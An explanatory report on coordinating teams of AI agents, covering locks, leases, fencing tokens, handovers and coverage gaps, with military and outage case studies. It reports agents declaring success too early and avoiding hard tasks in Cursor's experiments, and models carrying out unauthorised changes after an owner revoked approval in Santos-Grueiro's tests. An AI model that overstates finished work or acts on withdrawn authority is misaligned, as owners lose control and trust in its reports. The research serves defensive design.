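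Cursor then switched to optimistic control, in which agents could read the file freely but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and sturdier, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a hard problem as a whole, and work went on for long periods without progress. Better locking would not have solved this, because a lock only protects tasks that agents try to claim.

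In the next design, a planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for getting it done and could create workers, and a judge decided whether to run another cycle. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up each cycle and the plan could not adapt to new discoveries. Cursor then merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was finished. It began to pause at random, do the work itself, create only a few narrow tasks and declare success too early.

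In the final design, a root planner owns the whole goal and writes no code. It creates tasks and can give part of its area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker picks up a task, works on its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. The planner is not told which worker has picked up a task. When the worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a report of what the worker did, including any concerns and departures from the task. Agents therefore still choose their own narrow tasks at the lowest level, but a planner is always responsible for the larger problem.

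Cursor also removed an integrator that had checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, and ran for a week without human intervention. Lin deliberately accepted a small, steady error rate. When every commit had to be perfect, a single typing mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. This tolerance suits a draft browser, where another agent can repair a bad change an hour later, but would be a poor choice for a payment server.

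These are Cursor's accounts of its own work. It had no control group and changed its models and prompts along the way. Commits per hour measure activity rather than quality, and Cursor never meant outsiders to use the browser. The failures are more convincing than the successes, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test, run at Google and MIT, that compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated as peers, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator and links between peers. The test covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations.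 Every structure had the same tools and total computing budget, so the members of a team had to split the computing that a single agent had to itself.

The table shows how success rates changed compared with a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
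| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On Terminal-Bench, the sixth benchmark, independent agents gained 1.7 per cent and centralised teams lost 19.2 per cent. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

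Results depended heavily on how well the work could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could study news, another company filings and a third operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third was necessary.

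Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures in the agents' logs. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 53 per cent for a single agent.

Coordination failures, such as conflicts over who had which task, occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues blame the complexity of the hybrid protocol. Another possible cause is that hybrid agents took direction from both a superior and peers, which the military principle of unity of command is supposed to prevent.

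The study's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. They calculate the threshold from a term in their equation that was no longer significant when they allowed for having only six benchmarks. The term that remained significant shows mainly that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well. However, the rule did match the results in 15 of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark.

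The researchers later tested three stronger models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 45 per cent alone to 48 per cent in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36 to 50 per cent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34 to 48 per cent. The equation had correctly predicted the best structure in 87 per cent of held-out cases with the older models, but it failed with the new ones. It predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, and they were best for none.

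Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little capacity left for reasoning. Cursor could run hundreds of agents partly because it spent far more on computing, and partly because its worker agents did not talk to one another.

### Central control and mission command

Whoever assigns a task must also decide how much of the method to prescribe. Mission command leaves most of the method to subordinates. Its supporters argue that the people closest to events see changes first and can carry on when the radio fails. Supporters of central control reply that aircraft and long-range missiles are scarce and can be used across a whole theatre, so one headquarters has to set priorities for them. Subordinates who each act sensibly can also get in one another's way.

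The Gulf War supports both sides. General Horner's central clearance of Army fire protected his aircraft but made gunners lose targets. When corps commanders moved their own lines, they left ground that aircraft could not freely attack. Armed forces often compromise by setting priorities centrally and leaving execution to crews and units.

Cursor's planners use something close to mission command, because a worker receives a task and chooses how to complete it. Lin found that this made the wording of the goal very important. When told to implement web standards, agents spent their time on features that few people use and gave too little attention to speed until the instructions mentioned it. Soldiers would infer some of these expectations from shared training. Lin had more success with firm limits, such as a ban on partial implementations, than with reminders to finish the work. Asking for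 20 to 100 tasks also produced much more ambitious plans than asking for many tasks.

Mission command also needs subordinates who speak up when an order makes no sense. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can discourage a junior from voicing doubts. Language models may have a similar weakness because they tend to please the user and follow instructions. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain because each request looks acceptable on its own. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question an ambiguous request even when no rule forbids it.

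### What has to pass with a task

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating a task should pass on accountability for it, as well as authority and responsibility. The delegator would have to make roles, boundaries and intent clear, and the parties would need some basis for trusting each other. Their proposal draws heavily on research into human organisations.

Suppose the deployment agent asks a database agent to change the customer database so that a new checkout page can store discount codes. The database agent would have authority to alter two named tables. Its limits might be that it must finish by four o'clock, delete no records and pass the work to nobody else. It also needs to know the purpose, or it might store the codes in a format that the page cannot read. To check the work, the deployment agent needs a test to run and access to the log. Otherwise it has to rely on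 the database agent's report that the change worked. For accountability, the log should identify which agent made each change, and a named person should answer for the result.

How much checking a task needs depends partly on how easily someone can verify and undo it. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so the delegator hardly needs to trust the agent that wrote it. Open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or a laborious review. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter control over irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than over drafts. An open auction is therefore safest for tasks that are easy to check and undo. For a deletion, the company could choose the agent directly and require approval beforehand, because monitoring afterwards would come too late.

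Checking an agent's work can also take more effort than doing the work. An agent with a small task may do better to finish it alone or use a subagent with known abilities than to negotiate with an unfamiliar one and verify the result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for high-stakes work, a human could be cheaper than an AI agent once the cost of monitoring the agent is included.

An agent that wins a task still needs permission to do it. In Smith's protocol, the award message contains the data the contractor needs to start, plus any information it requested in its bid. If the company gives every possible bidder access to the tables in advance, the losing agents can alter them too. It would be safer for the program that records the award to grant permission at the same time and withdraw it when the contract ends.

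## Keeping a claim exclusive and handing it over

Withdrawing permission at the end of a contract is easy if the agent reports that it has finished. If the agent goes silent, nobody can tell whether it has crashed, has lost its connection or is about to resume. Whoever assigned the task then has to decide when a second agent can safely take over.

### Locks and leases

A lock is a record that reserves a resource for one party until that party releases it. If an agent locks the customer database and then crashes, the database stays locked until somebody intervenes. This was one of the problems with Cursor's shared file.

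A lease is an exclusive claim that lapses at a set time unless the holder renews it, so a crashed holder blocks the others only until then. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for workstations that kept copies of files from a central server. They estimated that even leases as short as 10 seconds kept the server's load within 5 per cent of its level with leases that never expired.

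The grantor cannot safely reassign a 60-second lease after 60 seconds, because its clock and the holder's may run at different speeds. Gray and Cheriton point out that this is dangerous only if the grantor's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, since the grantor could then reassign the lease while the holder is still using it; the opposite errors only waste time.

Burns, Rees and Long (2000), in *Safe caching in a distributed file system for network attached storage*, work out how much longer than the lease the grantor must wait. If the rates of the two clocks differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε, a lease that lasts τ seconds on the holder's clock lasts at most τ(1 + ε) seconds on the grantor's. For a 60-second lease and a difference of 1 per cent, the grantor must wait 60 × 1.01 = 60.6 seconds. If instead each clock could be wrong by 1 per cent against true time, the holder's might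 run slow while the grantor's ran fast, and the wait would be 60 × 1.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 61.2 seconds. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide to a locking method for the Redis database, gives 1 to 2 per cent as a typical allowance.

When each side starts timing the lease also matters. In Burns and colleagues' protocol, the holder counts from when it sends its request, and the grantor starts no earlier than when it replies. A slow network then shortens the holder's usable time but never causes it to overrun the lease. If the holder counted from the arrival of the reply, and the reply took 3 seconds, it could still be acting 2.4 seconds after the grantor had given the lease to someone else.

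An agent built on a language model may spend much longer than a minute on a single command, so a separate program would have to renew the agent's lease. The renewals would show that this program is running, but not that the agent is making progress.

### Fencing tokens

Even correct timing may not keep a claim exclusive, because a holder can stall and then resume without noticing that its lease has ended. Kleppmann (2016) describes this sequence with two grants numbered 33 and 34. The example below applies it to a 60-second lease on the customer database.

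| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Agent A receives grant 33 |
| 12:00:58 | A checks that its lease is still valid, then stalls |
| 12:01:01 | The grantor has waited more than 60.6 seconds and gives agent B grant 34 |
| 12:01:05 | B changes a customer's record |
| 12:01:40 | A wakes and sends its own change to the same record |

A did check its lease, and checking again just before the write would not help, because A could stall between that check and the write. Kleppmann lists many causes of such stalls. Some programs pause to clear unused memory, occasionally for minutes, and the database system HBase once had this bug. The network can also delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, it held up messages for about 90 seconds. AI agents can stall in more ways, because they wait for replies from the model, for slow tools and for people who have to approve things.

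The remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises with each new grant. Each agent attaches its number to every request, and the database stores the highest number it has received. Once B has written with number 34, the database refuses A's request with number 33, regardless of what A believes or what its clock shows.

Google's lock service, Chubby, uses the same idea. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, calls the token a sequencer. It contains the lock's name, whether the holder has it exclusively, and the grant number. A programmer needs to add only two statements and one parameter to an existing system to ensure that one server at a time writes to a file store. One statement acquires the lock, the parameter carries the grant number with each write, and the other statement makes the file store reject writes whose number is too low.

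If only writes carry the token, an update can still be lost. Suppose B has read the customer's record but not yet changed it when A wakes up. The database has not yet received B's token, 34, so it accepts A's change, and B then overwrites that change based on its earlier read. Kleppmann therefore wants the token on every access, including reads. Alternatively, as Burrows describes, the resource can check the token against the lock service's own records.

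A token protects the database from a holder that has stalled, but it does not save the work A had in progress. Burns and colleagues raise this objection against a cruder measure, also called fencing, in which the disks reject all requests from a computer that has lost contact with the lock server. Changes that the computer has not yet saved never reach the disk, and its programs go on using outdated copies. With their lease, a computer that is still running but has stopped getting replies can save its work and stop before the lease runs out.

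Some lock services cannot supply a token. Kleppmann mainly criticized Redlock, which grants a lock when a majority of five servers agree. Redlock produces no rising number and depends on the servers' clocks. If A holds the lock on servers 1, 2 and 3, and the clock on server 3 jumps forward, B can also obtain it from servers 3, 4 and 5. Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended it as safe in practice. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, both men agree that tokens give a stronger guarantee where the resource supports them.

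### Resources that cannot check a number

Suppose A's delayed action is an email telling customers that the payment page is down, and B has already sent one. The customers' mail servers don't check grants, so they will accept both. The company could send all outgoing mail through a gateway that checks tokens, but the gateway can't stop a message after sending it. Similarly, a missile launcher can check a number before firing, but after that a change of authority matters only if the missile accepts commands in flight.

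When a server cannot check sequencers, Chubby relies on a delay instead. If a holder releases its lock normally, another client can take it at once. If the holder crashes or disappears, Chubby stops others from taking the lock for a period the holder chose in advance, up to a minute, so that any delayed requests can arrive first. The limit prevents a faulty program from blocking a resource for long. Burrows calls the method imperfect, and it would not have protected against the 90-second delay at GitHub.

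How much this matters depends on what the lock is for. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage. A simple lock is enough if its failure means a customer gets the same email twice, but the resource has to check if a failure could mean a corrupted file or the wrong dose of a drug. When a harmful action is irreversible and the resource cannot check, the company's best option is to make sure A can no longer act, by cancelling its credential or switching off its machine, and to let any messages already on their way arrive before B starts.

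### The compiler project

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents shared one codebase without an orchestrator. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. It could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

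An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, named after the task, into a folder called "current_tasks" in its own copy of the code. It then sent the change to a shared repository managed by git, a program that keeps successive versions of files. *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, reconstructs the sequence of commands in simplified form.

Two agents could create the same file at the same moment, each in its own copy. But git accepts a change to the shared version only if it builds on the latest one. The first agent's claim changed the shared version, so git rejected the second agent's claim. When the second agent fetched the update, it found the task taken and picked another. The method needs no clock or manager because a single repository orders all the claims. Each task had its own file, so agents also did not have to queue for a single lock, unlike Cursor's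 agents.

The claims had other weaknesses. Carlini describes no expiry time for them. One agent accidentally killed the program that kept it running. An agent that did this while holding a claim would have left its file in the folder until another agent removed it. Carlini also found that the model could not tell time and would spend hours running tests, so the agents would have struggled to keep to a time limit by themselves. Agents frequently changed the same lines as each other, which caused merge conflicts, but they could usually resolve them.

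A more serious problem appeared when the agents started to compile the Linux kernel. Until then they had worked through hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could claim a different failure. The kernel was one enormous test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, running 16 agents achieved no more than running one.

Exclusive claims could not prevent this, because a claim covers only the name of a task, not everything the work touches. UT Austin teaches a stricter test, under which two tasks are independent only if neither changes a file that the other reads or changes. By that standard the kernel was a single task, regardless of how the agents named their parts of it.

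Carlini solved the problem by having each agent test the new compiler on its own share of the kernel's files. GCC, an established compiler, built a random selection of most of the files, and the new compiler built the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the agent's share. If it failed, the agent could hand some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. Agents then found different bugs in different files. Some remaining faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed a separate search for pairs.

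### Stale authority

Git checks each change when it arrives. Many systems check earlier, so an action can take effect under stale authority, which was valid when checked but has since lapsed, been revoked or lost its basis.

Such a check brought down part of Amazon's cloud on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a planning program that regularly issued new lists of network addresses for a database service, and three independent programs that applied them. Each of the three checked only once, before starting, that its list was newer than the one in use. One of them then ran unusually slowly. While it worked, a second program applied a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow program, relying on its early check, overwrote the new list with its old one. The second program's clean-up then deleted that old list, which left the service's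 address record empty. Customers could not connect for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

The lists already had an order, which could have served as a fencing token. Comparing the order as part of each write would have stopped the old list. Leases then complicated the recovery. AWS's management software holds a lease on every physical server, and many had expired during the outage. There were so many to re-establish that new ones timed out before the work was complete. Engineers had to restrict incoming requests and restart some of the software, and restoring all the leases took about three hours.

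AI agents keep records between tasks, so they often rely on old checks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored credential that still works long after the user meant it to lapse. In the 435 works the paper reviews, researchers paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve such records than to how to govern or withdraw them.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when an owner withdraws approval after an agent has read it. An agent prepares to install a new version of a program, then the owner cancels the approval. The program and its destination have not changed, so a check of version numbers passes. A fencing token would not help either, since no other agent has taken over.

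His remedy is to check authority in the same indivisible operation that makes the effect permanent. The check requires a live approval for this exact action, given under facts that still hold. Any necessary earlier steps must be complete, and the branch of work that the action belongs to must not have been cancelled. All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose an owner gives approval 3 when a support ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. A system that checks each item separately finds that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 matches the current version, so it allows a change that no live approval covers. Santos-Grueiro gives computer-checked proofs that his rule prevents this error, provided that the services issuing approvals are honest and every action passes through the check.

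This problem occurs in real products. He found 17 published security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which an approval did not cover what the product did. In five, something had changed after the approval. For instance, OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the fault is elsewhere.

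He then gave five models 18 office-style tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs out of 36 completed the task through an unauthorised change. Anthropic's service refused some of Fable's runs as possible security risks, so Fable's figures cover only the remaining runs.

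| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The first column partly reflects bad luck, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the other 14, GPT still made 8 unauthorised changes and Gemma made 13. Notifying the agents of the change worked well, but giving them a status tool worked only for GPT, which used it after the change in 34 runs. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it had sent its own change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it.

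LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, pauses for a person's approval and then carries out the action without calling the model again. If the owner changes something in between, even an attentive agent can't detect it. In 23 such runs, LangChain made 28 unauthorised changes without the added check and none with it.

Another test covered three services, each with four authorised and four unauthorised cases. Without protection, all 12 unauthorised actions went through. Rechecking the resource just before acting stopped three. Of the nine it missed, three lost their authority after the recheck. The other six relied on forged or incomplete evidence or on a branch of work that was no longer valid, and the recheck didn't examine these. A full check inside the write stopped all 12, and every authorised action still succeeded. In a separate test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs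 and tried to publish the results after the owner had silently revoked approval. All 12 attempts succeeded when the system checked only versions, and none did when it checked approval. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent published to a test site instead, as its instructions allowed.

These tasks were synthetic, and a check inside the write is bound to score perfectly when the researcher grades it by the same rule. The measurements of overhead are more informative. The program that selects the evidence added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. However, the strict check makes competing agents repeat work. When 16 workers tried to change the same item at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first change made their approvals out of date.

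The problem is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the resource, because no single operation can check both. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that the resource can use once, before a set time. This is another lease, and it has the same weakness. If the owner revokes the approval just after the service issues the reservation, the action may still happen until the reservation expires. The reservation can be short, though. In cloud tests with 16 workers on separate items, 0.3 seconds was enough for more than 99 per cent of the actions.

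### Military handover

Leases and tokens determine which agent holds a claim, but they do not prepare the next holder to take over. Armies have procedures for handing over a position because the enemy may attack during the handover.

In a relief in place, one unit replaces another and takes over its area and mission on the orders of a higher headquarters. Under US Army doctrine, the two commanders agree beforehand on the time or event at which responsibility passes. The outgoing commander is in charge of everyone in the area until then, including incoming troops who have already arrived, and the incoming commander is in charge of everyone afterwards, including outgoing troops who have not yet left. The troops therefore have a single commander even if the enemy attacks when half of each unit is in position.

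A battle handover line is a line on the ground where responsibility for the fight passes between a stationary force and one moving through it, such as a screening force falling back through the main defences. The commander over both forces sets the line, normally close enough for the stationary force to support the moving one with its own weapons. The two forces exchange liaison officers and recognition signals, and the moving force reports when its last element has passed.

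Air traffic controllers separate the steps further. In US practice, the first controller offers the aircraft to the second before the aircraft reaches the boundary. The second controller finds it on the radar and accepts it, and the first then tells the pilot to change radio frequency. Until the aircraft crosses the boundary, the second controller normally needs the first one's agreement to turn it or change its altitude. The controllers over northern Iraq in 1994 skipped all of these steps with the Black Hawks.

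An agreed time, place or event, together with explicit acceptance by the incoming party, fixes the moment of transfer in these procedures. The briefing beforehand lets the incoming party know what it is accepting. The table compares these procedures with the software described above.

| Step | Lease with fencing token | Compiler project |
|---|---|---|
| Something sets the moment | Yes, the new grant | Yes, the claim that git accepts |
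| The incoming party learns the state of the work | No | Partly, from notes and progress files |
| The incoming party accepts before the outgoing one lets go | No | No |
| One party is in charge of unfinished work during the change | No, though the resource can refuse the old holder | No |
| Others affected learn of the change | Only if they consult the lock service | Yes, when they next fetch the shared version |

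Software can set the moment of handover more precisely than an army can, because a database that has received a request under claim number 34 will reject any later request under number 33. But agent systems mostly lack the other parts of a military handover, which are the briefing, the successor's acceptance and the rule for half-finished work.

When a server in the Chubby lock service fails, its replacement picks a higher number and rejects requests that carry the old number. It rebuilds the list of locks from a stored record and warns all clients that they may have missed messages. It resumes normal service only after every client has acknowledged the warning or let its session expire. Burrows writes that the takeover code has been "a rich source of interesting bugs" because it runs much less often than the rest. Armies rehearse replacing one unit with another for a similar reason, and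 a company could have its agents practise by handing over work when nothing is wrong.

Suppose the deployment agent has to pass a release to a second agent after updating three of five payment servers. It first writes down what it has done, what remains and what it was about to do. The second agent checks this against the servers themselves and then accepts. The lock service issues the next number, and the servers store it immediately, before the second agent changes anything. The first agent can still read, so that it can answer questions, but it can no longer change anything. The orchestrator records the transfer and informs the security and cost-saving agents.

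If the first agent has crashed, it cannot brief the second agent or hand over the claim. The second agent has to wait out the lease and any delayed requests, treat the state of the release as unknown, and inspect all five servers before changing any of them.

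## Coverage gaps

While a second agent waits for a crashed agent's lease to expire, nobody is working on the release. That gap is deliberate, and everyone can calculate when it will end. The worst gaps are usually the ones nobody knows about, because each party that could act has a reason to think it doesn't need to.

A coverage gap can arise in several ways. The person who divided the work may have left the task off the list. The task's owner may have stopped without telling anyone, or may lack the means to do it. Two parties may each believe the other is handling it, as with the helicopters that no controller was tracking over northern Iraq. Or everyone may know that nobody has acted yet and wait for someone else to make the effort.

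### Pearl Harbor, 1941

In 1941 Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the US Army in Hawaii, and Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet based there. The Army had to protect the fleet in harbour, with the Navy's support, but neither officer reported to the other. According to the Roberts Commission, a presidential inquiry, they were supposed to coordinate by "mutual cooperation" (U.S. Senate, 1942).

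The joint Army-Navy plan gave the Navy long-range air patrols, out to 700 or 800 miles, and gave the Army a patrol close to shore. The Army also ran the radar stations and most of the anti-aircraft guns on land. But the plan would take effect only if Washington ordered it or the local commanders agreed to invoke it, and neither happened. Because the plan was not in effect, the Navy flew long-range patrols only during drills and in the areas where its ships were operating.

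On 27 November Washington warned both commanders that war could begin at any moment. Short ordered the lowest of three alerts, which covered only sabotage. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, he worried about sabotage by residents of Japanese origin and did not want visible preparations to stir up the population. He had the radar run from four to seven each morning. He assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, Kimmel assumed that the Army had the radar fully in operation, and neither asked the other. When they met several times the following week, they discussed which service should garrison Wake and Midway.

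On 7 December the radar closed on schedule at seven, except at one station where a trainee had asked to stay on. At about 7:02 he detected a large flight of aircraft 130 miles away and reported it to an inexperienced lieutenant at the information centre, who knew that some American aircraft might be nearby and took no action. The Navy had not yet assigned any officers to the centre. At 7:12 the naval base received a report that a destroyer had attacked a submarine off the harbour, but no alert followed. The Japanese attack began at 7:55 and killed 2,403 people.

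The Roberts Commission held that each commander had committed a dereliction of duty by failing to consult the other. A joint committee of Congress concluded in 1946 that the commanders had made errors of judgment, not derelictions of duty, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The committee also looked at how the services were organised. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946) lists among its main conclusions that intelligence work needs centralised authority and a clear allocation of responsibilities. The headings in the U.S. Congress' *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946) include the lessons that personal friendship is no substitute for liaison and that anyone who delegates authority has a duty to inspect how it is used.

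The Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995) spreads the blame more widely. It describes the two men as cordial, but says they "felt it inappropriate to inquire into one another's professional domains", which was apparently normal at the time. It also shows that the gap remained even after the Army's chief of staff directly ordered Short to undertake reconnaissance. Short thought the order was misworded, because the Navy had taken over that job earlier in the year. His reply described his precautions against sabotage and did not mention reconnaissance, and apparently nobody in Washington noticed the omission.

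Better coordination might not have prevented the attack. The Navy had too few aircraft to search all the way around Hawaii for long, and the 1995 review acknowledges that a partial search might have missed the Japanese carriers. But it points out that Kimmel could still have ordered a partial search and used ships as lookouts. If Short had known that nobody was searching, he would also have had less reason to keep his fighters on four hours' notice.

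### Leyte Gulf, 1944

Nearly three years later, two American fleets left a strait unguarded after US forces had landed on the Philippine island of Leyte. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Leyte Gulf* explains that Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid's Seventh Fleet supported the landings directly, with six pre-war battleships and 18 small escort carriers, and that Kinkaid served under General Douglas MacArthur. Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet had the fast carriers and modern battleships, and Halsey served under Admiral Chester Nimitz. The fleets' nearest common superiors were the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington.

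A Japanese force could reach the landing area through the San Bernardino Strait, to the north. On 24 October Halsey signalled to his own commanders that a group of battleships and cruisers "will be formed" as Task Force 34. Kinkaid's staff intercepted the signal and concluded that the new force would guard the strait. Halsey meant it as a plan for later, but he said so over a short-range radio that Kinkaid could not hear. That evening Halsey reported that he was going north with three groups to attack the Japanese carriers, which were a decoy. Kinkaid understood this to mean that Halsey's carriers were leaving and Task Force 34 was staying, but Halsey took the battleships too.

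Some of Halsey's officers saw the danger. Naval Gazing's *The World Wonders* recounts that Rear Admiral Gerald Bogan called to report that the navigation lights in the strait, normally dark, were on, but a staff officer dismissed the warning. Vice Admiral Willis Lee, who was to command Task Force 34, sent a similar warning that had no effect. At about four in the morning, after the Japanese had passed through the strait, Kinkaid finally asked Halsey whether Task Force 34 was guarding it. The Japanese then surprised a group of escort carriers off Samar and sank one carrier and three of its escorts before turning back.

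*Tarnished Victory* blames the Joint Chiefs for keeping command in the Pacific divided despite several chances to unify it. Halsey similarly wrote in his autobiography, quoted in Citizendium's *Battle of Leyte Gulf*, that the battle might have gone differently if both fleets had been under the same command. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, since many historians blame him for falling for the decoy. Naval Gazing calls his decision to take every ship puzzling, but argues that divided command made the consequences much worse.

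Divided command explains Kinkaid's mistake. He relied on a signal meant for someone else, and no nearby commander had the job of telling him who was responsible for the strait. It does not explain why Halsey's staff dismissed warnings from Bogan and Lee, who were under Halsey's command. A single commander over both fleets could have made Halsey's mistake, although Kinkaid would probably have learned of it sooner.

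### The volunteer's dilemma

Kinkaid would presumably have acted if he had known the strait was open, but people sometimes fail to act even when they know help is needed. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 per cent among those who believed one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who believed four others were. Psychologists call this effect diffusion of responsibility.

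The victim would not necessarily have been worse off with more listeners. If each of five people has a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that nobody helps is 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a single listener. The extra people almost exactly offset each person's lower chance of helping, without making the victim any safer.

Logicians use the same term for a different idea, which concerns blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) says that a decision mechanism allows diffusion when two agents can both be responsible for the same outcome. Its example is a river whose fish die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so each can blame the other. Short and Kimmel were in much the same position if either radar or patrols alone would have given enough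 warning.

Game theorists use the volunteer's dilemma to study the incentive to wait. Each of N parties can act at a cost c. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit b larger than c. Otherwise, everyone receives nothing. The parties choose at the same time and cannot communicate.

Suppose the parties are all alike and each holds back with probability q. A party that acts receives b − c for certain. One that holds back receives b unless all the others also hold back, which is worth b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium these must be equal, since otherwise everyone would prefer one choice. This gives

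q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that all N parties hold back is q multiplied by itself N times, or

P(nobody acts) = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Without assigned roles, the chance that no one acts, leaving a gap, keeps rising towards c/b, here 20 per cent, as the number of parties grows. With ten parties, two or more also act about half the time, producing an overlap.

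The game also has equilibria in which one party always acts and the others never do, which closes the gap. But the parties need some way to agree on who will act, and assigning an owner provides one.

### How far the model applies to AI agents

The formula fits best when each agent has its own score or budget, helping the group uses up some of that score or budget, and the agents cannot see one another's choices. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, in which an agent can either answer its own case or use its turn to find out which option is unsafe in another agent's case. The information helps only the other agent.

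*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests language models on the volunteer's dilemma. A volunteer receives nothing, the others receive $1 each if somebody volunteers, and everyone loses $5 if nobody does. Volunteering therefore costs $1 and a volunteer's help is worth $6 to each of the others, so with five players the formula predicts that nobody will volunteer about 11 per cent of the time. The paper reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. But the rules told them to maximise their own payout, which a company would rarely tell its agents to do.

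Models also do not reliably play as the formula assumes. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), agents could contribute to a fund that protects the group from a collective loss. Some played with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a waste, so the best response was to contribute nothing. No model did this, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Such agents might leave fewer gaps than the equilibrium predicts but waste more work.

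The formula also holds only if each agent chooses independently. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions may all reach the same answer, in which case either all ten restart the server or none does. Copies that think alike need different roles or instructions more than a group of people would.

The model also leaves out mistaken beliefs. Kimmel thought the radar was already running, so he was not trying to avoid the burden of running it. An agent with no stake in the outcome can still leave a gap if it believes another agent owns the task or that its instructions forbid it to step in.

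### Unowned work in teams of AI agents

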